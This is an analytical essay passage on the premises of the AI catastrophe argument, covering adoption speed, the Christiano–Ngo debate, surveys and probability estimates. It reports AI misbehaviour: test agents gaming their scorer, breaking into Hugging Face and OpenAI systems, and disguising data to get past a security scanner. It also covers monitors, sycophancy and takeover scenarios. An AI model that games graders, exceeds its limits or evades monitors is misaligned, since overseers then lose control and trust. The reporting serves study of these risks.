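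The study seems to weaken the deployment premise, because a manager who pays for agents and gets 30 per cent more software has less reason to expand their role than one who gets 180 per cent more. But the formula also implies that better agents add almost nothing while people review every change, and that this limit would disappear if AI took over the review. Owners therefore have a strong reason to remove the human reviewers, who are also the people most likely to notice that an agent has done something it shouldn't have. Whether owners do so depends on how much they trust the agents, and on whether customers or the law require a human signature.

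### How fast organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think such bottlenecks will limit its effects more than its abilities will, because people and organisations take time to change. Kapoor and Narayanan had laid the basis for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without being autonomous agents.

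Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, so finding a hundred times as many promising molecules would not produce a hundred times as many cures. They do not regard this delay as fixed or always desirable. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently, and they criticise people who defend existing procedures for their own sake.

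One reply is that competition shortens the delay. Suppose two firms sell similar software, and one reviews every change its agents make while the other reviews a sample. If the second releases features twice as fast and its mistakes are tolerable, the first will have to follow or lose customers. New firms can also start without the habits and job descriptions that slow down old ones. But competition speeds up adoption mostly where the rules let firms choose how much checking they do. The reply is therefore strong for software but weak for drugs, because no company can gain an advantage by skipping a trial that the law requires of everyone. Hospitals also have reason to be careful, since one that loses patients' trust may never get it back.

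Another reply is based on AI's effect on AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated earlier in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, in a study released with heavy redactions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people had eight working hours each to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger.

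However, making a program run faster is a task with a clear score. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. In their own first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. If people still have to choose the research directions, AI research has the same kind of bottleneck as software, and faster experiments will add less and less to progress. Progress could speed up sharply if the next models learn to choose directions well, because that would remove the bottleneck.

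Faster research leads a hospital or a bank to change sooner only where a better model can overcome the obstacle, such as old software that current agents cannot operate or instructions too vague for them to follow. Where the obstacle is a licence, a contract or a union agreement, the organisation will adopt AI no earlier, but the system it adopts will be far more capable than the ones available when the debate began. A long delay therefore helps safety by giving people time to study weaker systems in limited roles, but it also carries a risk, because some institutions may have their first serious experience of AI with a very strong system.

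AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than anyone else. They understand the models, don't need outside permission to use them on their own code, and each expects to gain from moving first. Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about most of the economy, the few organisations that design the next systems could adopt AI much faster.

The deployment premise sets no date, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. The evidence against it would be stronger if organisations kept people in charge of important decisions even after AI became cheaper and at least as good at making them. Courts, aviation authorities and medical regulators may well do so, but this seems less likely at software firms, where the pressure to hand decisions to AI is already visible.

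## Incidents and whether failures are corrected in time

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by letting it fail in small ways and repairing it. The correction premise is that repairs to AI will come too late. Its defenders used to argue that AI would improve too suddenly for anyone to learn from failures. Many now argue that people will lose control of AI despite having plenty of failures to learn from.

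### A sudden jump in ability

Tom Adamczewski traced this change in his 2019 work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He pointed out that the older argument, which Nick Bostrom made most fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, depends heavily on the assumption that an AI system will jump from modest to overwhelming ability.

A system with bad aims might behave well while it is weak and turn on people once it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If ability rises gradually, earlier systems with similar aims will probably try this too soon, or lie clumsily, and people will learn what to look for. Gradual progress also means that the most capable system has rivals nearly as capable, so it could not easily overpower everybody. A sudden jump in ability removes both protections. People would get no practice on weaker systems and might not recover from their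 first serious mistake.

The correction premise is therefore easy to defend if there is a jump, but so far AI has improved in many visible steps. Even the steep rise on the freelance projects described earlier came through a series of models over about a year. That may still be too fast for a government to keep up with, and AI that automates AI research could produce something close to a jump. Some people who take the older argument seriously think a jump is unlikely, but that even a modest chance of one is worth preparing for.

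### A gradual loss of control

In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human preferences, described how AI could lead to disaster gradually. He observes that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure easily. A police department can count reported crimes, but it cannot easily measure how safe people are. An AI system selected for reducing reported crime may at first do so by preventing crime. Later, the easiest way to reduce the count further may be to make crimes harder to report. Suppose the department notices, adds a survey of victims, and selects a system that does well on both measures. The new system is even better at producing good figures, and the officers understand less about how it does so.

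Much the same could happen in companies, schools and ministries. No single failure would be bad enough to make anyone give up the systems, which on the whole make people richer. But as AI reasoning increasingly replaced human reasoning in determining what happens, people would eventually lose the ability to change course, with no clear moment when this happened.

Christiano also describes a more abrupt ending. Some systems may seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gets them more of it. Once the economy depends on them, a war or natural disaster could set off many failures at once, and people could not switch the systems off without losing services they need to live. He expects a mixture of this and the slow decline, and thinks the slow decline may itself turn abrupt if people try to resist it.

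Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, found the slow decline unconvincing. He argued that new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that people usually stop using them in ways that prove harmful. A catastrophe of unprecedented size should prompt unprecedented efforts to prevent it. He also doubted that competition would leave everyone without a choice. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, governments regulate banks and hospitals heavily, and companies prosper mostly through innovation, which is hard to measure.

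Christiano answered that he was not assuming any increase in competition. Money, user numbers and survival are measurable over long periods, so organisations that pursue them coherently will keep gaining influence, as they do now. He also accepted that AI would bring enormous benefits, but people's share of control can shrink even while everyone gets richer.

Ngo's deeper objection was that a system would need broad understanding and long-term planning to hide the true crime rate from surveys and researchers for years. A system that capable could also understand a vague instruction such as "keep people safe", so its developers would not have to rely on crude targets. If it understood the instruction and deceived them anyway, it would be the familiar kind of misaligned agent, and the slow decline would not be a separate danger. Christiano replied that he had never meant to separate the two,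 and that the question for him was which aims the systems would learn.

That led them to discuss which measures a system would learn to satisfy. Developers train a system on cheap feedback, such as ratings of a week's work. After release they can judge it by slower and far more expensive methods, such as a year-long study of its effects. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines to study the most powerful systems. A system that had not been trained on such studies would have little practice at fooling them, so if it did well, the most likely explanation would be that it was following its instructions. Christiano thought the two kinds of feedback would differ less. Developers would choose the training methods that did best on the slow measures, and might train on 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. A system that had learned to do whatever its overseers would rate highly would then pass both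 kinds of test, and would go wrong only where the overseers could not judge the result.

Ngo and Christiano agreed more by the end than they had at the start. Both thought the outcome depends on how aims learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, and Christiano put the chance of a friendly result, if people really try for one, somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. Ngo still asked why people could not keep replacing bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they might keep trying and failing, particularly if progress accelerated so much that serious effort began only five to ten years before AI transformed everything. His version of the premise therefore also depends on speed. It requires AI to spread faster than people repair it, though not a jump.

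### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

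Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and discovered that they could leave notes for one another on an internal software service. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments, and agreed rules for vetoing one another's plans.

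On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Agents got into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reports that they also downloaded four private code repositories.

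### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while METR puts more weight on their concern with how they would be scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into their targets, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They wanted to find out how it worked and fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model detected an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30.

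OpenAI was not running the check the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the data they already had. The agents formed their beliefs about the scorer on their own, from a published paper about the tests, and attacked another company because of them. In the reward-seeking experiments, by contrast, researchers had to plant beliefs about a grader before they could measure the effect of those beliefs.

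The case is strong evidence that capable models will pursue a score far beyond the limits of a task. The instructions made clear that only the intended weakness counted, and many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

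OpenAI's review suggests that the tendency came from earlier training, in which models had sometimes earned high scores by cheating or by probing parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. Both behaviours became more common during training that contributed to the main model in the attack.

The evidence that the agents wanted lasting power is much weaker. They gathered credentials, access and computing resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, and 66 of the 100 showed a broad interest in such things, but they wanted them in order to pass the tests. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. The group could still be harmful, just as an army can be aggressive even if its soldiers accept the risk of death. When Hugging Face revoked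 their access, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. METR's inquiry did not cover whether they would have done something worse under other conditions.

The agents often tried to deceive automated checks, but METR found little sign that they were hiding from people. This is roughly what Ngo's argument predicts, because training had given the agents far more practice against automated graders than against human investigators. The agents also did not disguise their written reasoning, which OpenAI tries to avoid training on. If developers started to train on everything they use to catch misbehaviour, investigators could lose this advantage.

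The case was unusual in several ways. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and had never meant to release. The agents were given hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its ordinary products could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. METR's findings are uncertain, partly because OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. The investigators also had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running that model had joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

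### Two months of warnings

The ability to do this did not appear overnight. OpenAI's report records a series of earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed such activity at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the internal service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
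| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents with the break-in |

This sequence looks much more like Christiano's story than like a treacherous turn. Each failure seemed tolerable at the time. After the service broke down, OpenAI repaired the particular weaknesses the agents had used, but the leaders handling incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating or understand why it mattered. The agents still tended to look for weaknesses, and they found another within about a day of the restart.

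OpenAI also learned of the attack late, which is one of the main findings in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

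By then the attack was long over, and people were only partly responsible for ending it. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably killed them, but does not know which. Before that, the agents had gone from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

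### Repairs, and who can check them

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. It blocked the tests on 20 July, shut down nearly all use of that family of research models by 23 July, and stopped all work with the main model on 25 July. It has since isolated its test systems more strictly and extended automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. Severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

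OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert alone might have achieved little, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The rule to pause when in doubt is therefore the more important change, though it will be hardest to follow when a pause is expensive.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI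 for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem, which it says faces "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants binding orders to change the company's practices, and these would probably matter more than the money.

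OpenAI is right that other companies have the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motives were behind them and how training produced those motives. A commenter on the forum version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if companies would not agree to it. This would help with correction in particular, because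 companies could learn from one another's failures before repeating them.

### Failures in everyday work

Testers often try to provoke bad behaviour, so failures in ordinary work are better evidence of how models behave in deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only on the company's chat system. A public project's rules called for results to be posted on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted them there. On another task, it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model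 disguised what it was sending.

Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so approving actions one by one is not enough. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. The company then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

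In this case correction worked largely as engineers would hope, because few people were using the model and OpenAI was watching it. The new tests also seem to be a useful guide to behaviour, since OpenAI found that models that did better on them behaved more safely in use. But OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents, and this far more serious failure happened in research systems that it monitored less.

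An earlier failure reached ordinary customers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas. OpenAI traced this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but the measured results looked good, so the company released the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of the release, after users complained.

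Christiano could point to this as an example of an easily measured target displacing a vaguer one, since the company put good figures ahead of people's judgement. Ngo could point out that the fault was obvious to the public and that the company simply went back to the previous version. A subtler change, such as a slight bias in the advice that millions of people receive, would have been harder to notice and might have lasted much longer.

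### Whether correction is keeping pace

Correction has worked so far, but it has come late. In all these cases people found the failure and could still stop it, which counts against the correction premise. The agents' reasoning was readable, and OpenAI could shut down a family of models within days of deciding to.

The delay before that decision is more worrying. OpenAI stopped work with the main model 60 days after the first sightings of agents on the internet, in late May. At the pace METR has recently measured, the length of tasks AI could complete grew by almost 50 per cent in that time. A two-month response is tolerable when the damage is limited to a few datasets and some private code, but it would be far too slow for agents that could do something irreversible in 13 hours.

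These cases also leave out dependence, the hardest part of Christiano's argument. OpenAI gave up a research prototype that no customer relied on, and it could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with one that had worked well enough the week before. A hospital or power company that had replaced its own staff with AI would have no such easy alternative. Few organisations depend on AI that much yet, so there is little evidence about what they would do. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is not encouraging, although it may have had more to do with misunderstanding the danger than with wanting to avoid a delay.

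The rate of serious incidents would be better evidence. If it fell as agents took on more work, correction would be keeping up with the growth in their use. Calculating the rate requires a full count of incidents and a measure of how much the agents did, and companies publish neither. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in a thousand test runs, but in a hundred million they would suggest that most agents stay within their limits. Even then, one of the eighty could be as serious as the break-in at Hugging Face.

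## Surveys and estimates of which premises people doubt

People who have studied the argument closely give its conclusion probabilities ranging from almost zero to more than three in four. An overall probability does not show which premises a person doubts, so the most useful estimates come from people who have given a probability for each premise.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith gave each of his premises a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The last column shows what the overall probability would be if that premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

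| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 7.9% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe ones much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

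The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 per cent. It is proportional to each probability, so halving any one of them halves the total. The two premises at 40 per cent have the most room to rise. If the first two premises were certain, the total would still be 9.9 per cent, so rapid progress in AI could not push his estimate above 10 per cent unless it also changed his mind about alignment or about what happens after things go wrong.

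Carlsmith gave disempowerment a probability of only 40 per cent, partly because he saw a large gap between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human control. When he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, he did not give new numbers for the individual premises.

He considered all these figures uncertain. With low and high guesses for each premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He also had more general doubts, because the argument describes a very specific future, and such predictions usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

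### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve of the reviews are public. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives nine reviewers' probabilities and the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, in per cent.

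| | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
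| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Nate Soares, who grouped the premises differently, gave the highest total, at more than 77 per cent.

The reviewers disagreed least about incentives. Eleven of the twelve gave a probability for that premise, and ten of those probabilities lie between 50 and 90 per cent. They disagreed far more about alignment and disempowerment. Kokotajlo's figure is five times Garfinkel's for alignment and about three times Garfinkel's for disempowerment. Thorstad's total is very low almost entirely because he doubts the same two premises, for the reasons in his critique of instrumental convergence.

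People also gave different reasons for their estimates. Wallace suspected that nobody could build such systems without already understanding their goals, in which case the mismatch premise would be less likely if the capability premise were true. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected correction to be fairly easy because rival AI systems, better computer security and control over computing power would all help. His exceptions were an explosive jump in ability and many systems keeping up the same deception over a long period. Soares expected governments and companies to respond so badly to warnings that humanity could fail even if alignment was not very hard.

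Taken together, the superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. Multiplying their medians for the first three gives 42 per cent, twice his 21 per cent. Multiplying their medians for the last three gives 0.5 per cent, about a fiftieth of his 25 per cent. They apparently expected companies to build dangerous systems and people to contain them. Part of the gap is a moral disagreement rather than a difference in prediction, because they gave only a 40 per cent chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, and nobody knows how well superforecasters predict events decades away.

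### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

Soares and Kokotajlo both objected to the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Many people are reluctant to give any uncertain claim more than about 90 per cent. Someone who splits an argument into ten steps and gives each one 90 per cent ends up with 35 per cent, even if every step is nearly certain. Soares used only three steps, at 85, 95 and 95 per cent, and multiplied them to get 77 per cent.

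Carlsmith tested his own estimate by cutting the argument to three premises. He gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent. He also rewrote the premises as reasons to expect a good outcome, and got about 95 per cent. But he had worked with the original numbers for a long time and deliberately kept the versions consistent, so this is a weak check. He replies more convincingly that merging premises can make the estimate too high, by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

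Soares and Lifland answered that many things also have to go right. For example, humanity might be safe only if researchers find a reliable method of alignment, every leading developer uses it, and it keeps working as systems improve. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of safety is 51 per cent. Whether it is more natural to list the conditions for safety or for catastrophe depends on which would happen without special effort, and that is a large part of what people disagree about.

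The premises may also share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that aligning AI is fundamentally hard, and that each of three premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true if it is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Each premise is then 50 per cent likely on its own, and multiplying the three probabilities gives a 12.5 per cent chance that all are true. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5 per cent.

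Conditional probabilities solve this problem in principle. In the example, if the first premise is true, alignment is more likely to be hard, so the probability of the second premise should rise to 82 per cent and that of the third to 89 per cent. The product is then correct. Carlsmith tried to reason this way, and thought serious damage much more likely once he assumed that safe systems were hard to build and unsafe ones tempting. This is difficult in practice because people find it hard to imagine having really learned that a premise is true.

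Multiplying probabilities for the premises may give lower estimates than judging the overall risk directly. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the overall probability at 65 per cent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, while their median overall estimate was 1 per cent, although the product of a group's medians need not equal its median overall estimate. Even a fivefold error is small compared with the gap between Thorstad and Soares, whose totals differ by a factor of nearly four million, so most of the disagreement is about the premises.

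### Surveys of AI researchers

For several years the best-known figure for expert opinion has been a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. It comes from an October 2023 survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. One version of the question asked how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

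AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the response rate at 15 per cent and gives several reasons to doubt that the result arose because worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who began answering reached the end. The strongest reason is that people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Women and people who had studied outside Asia tended to give less extreme or lower answers, but these differences partly offset each other because both women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond.

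Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. The researchers tried several wordings and the median was always 5 or 10 per cent, so the result does not depend on one phrase. But whatever the wording, people were asked to estimate something that many of them had hardly considered. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers do not generally dismiss the risk, but it does not reliably measure how large the risk is.

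Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a slightly altered version of the same question before the discussion. Prominent individuals also tend to give high numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, of more than 10 per cent within a decade, and from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, of about 50 per cent with no time limit. Journalists report such estimates because they are striking, so they are no guide to the average researcher's view.

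*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks. They estimated that 18 of these each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people carried on as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses (less than Hurricane Katrina cost). Five risks, none of which requires an AI system to have aims of its own, stayed above 10 per cent even with practical countermeasures: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

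*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a strong sign of unease, but they could want a slowdown because of misuse, unemployment or loss of control.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the 2023 question and found a median answer of 10 per cent among 241 models from 33 developers. Their answers varied much less than those of human experts. Models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

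Nearly all these surveys measure belief in the conclusion rather than the premises. A researcher who thinks powerful AI is a century away may put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and so may one who expects it next year but trusts that people could switch it off.

### Asking about the premises separately

One small survey covers the premises much more directly. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 responded (10 per cent). Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

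| Statement | Closest premise | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | Capability | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | Capability | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Future AI will be tools without goals | Optimisation | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | Power | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 |
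| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | Correction | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Safety researchers and other academics differed most about whether people could turn off an advanced AI, and least about whether drives for self-preservation would emerge. Many of the academics thus seem to accept that advanced AI might develop such drives, but doubt that it could stop people from turning it off. The sample included no more than about ten safety researchers, many of them from the same fellowship as Field, so the exact averages mean little. Still, the gap on turning AI off is large, and it is consistent with the superforecasters' low estimates for the later premises.

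Beliefs were also correlated. People who thought of AI as a tool tended to trust that it could be switched off and to think that others exaggerate catastrophic risk, while people who expected AI to develop its own drives tended to reject both ideas. This strengthens the worry about shared causes, because a person may judge all the premises from one general picture of AI instead of weighing each separately. The correlation does not show that the premises themselves are linked, since a mistaken picture could also produce it.

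Many respondents may not have considered the argument. Field found that 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Learning the argument may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read about it. Either way, someone who gives a low estimate without knowing the argument has not considered and rejected the power premise.

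### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the points where opponents' reasoning conflicts. They used AI models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, found the claims that could not both be true, and identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

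About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were over what causes what, and 26 per cent were over what will happen. Disputes about present facts made up 19 per cent, half the share the researchers had expected based on how often speakers mentioned facts. Only 11 per cent were over values.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, expects catastrophic risks to be manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about the correction premise, specifically whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the long history of new technologies and countermeasures applies when there may be no second chance.

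Across all the interviews, the most common pessimistic arguments were that a superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans and that technology would outpace oversight. The most common optimistic arguments were that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence and that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved. People therefore also dispute the capability, mismatch and power premises.

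The method has two clear limits: the podcast guests are well-known people whom one host found interesting, and the models had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked, which suggests that the extraction was reliable but doesn't address the choice of speakers.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get the two sides to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar, who helped write up its first attempt, describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast various risks and debated in stages, with incentives to be accurate and to argue well. Afterwards, the middle 90 per cent of their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 still ranged from less than one in a million to 37 per cent. One participant later complained that their group had hardly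 argued at all.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more intensive version with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31 hours. The groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and stayed far apart. They looked for questions whose answers might reduce the disagreement, but their forecasts implied that answering one of the best would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

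The sceptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This suggests that many sceptics have more doubt about how soon the danger could come than about whether it is possible. But the thousand-year question also covered harms milder than extinction, so the agreement may come partly from the broader definition.

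### How the dispute has moved since 2022

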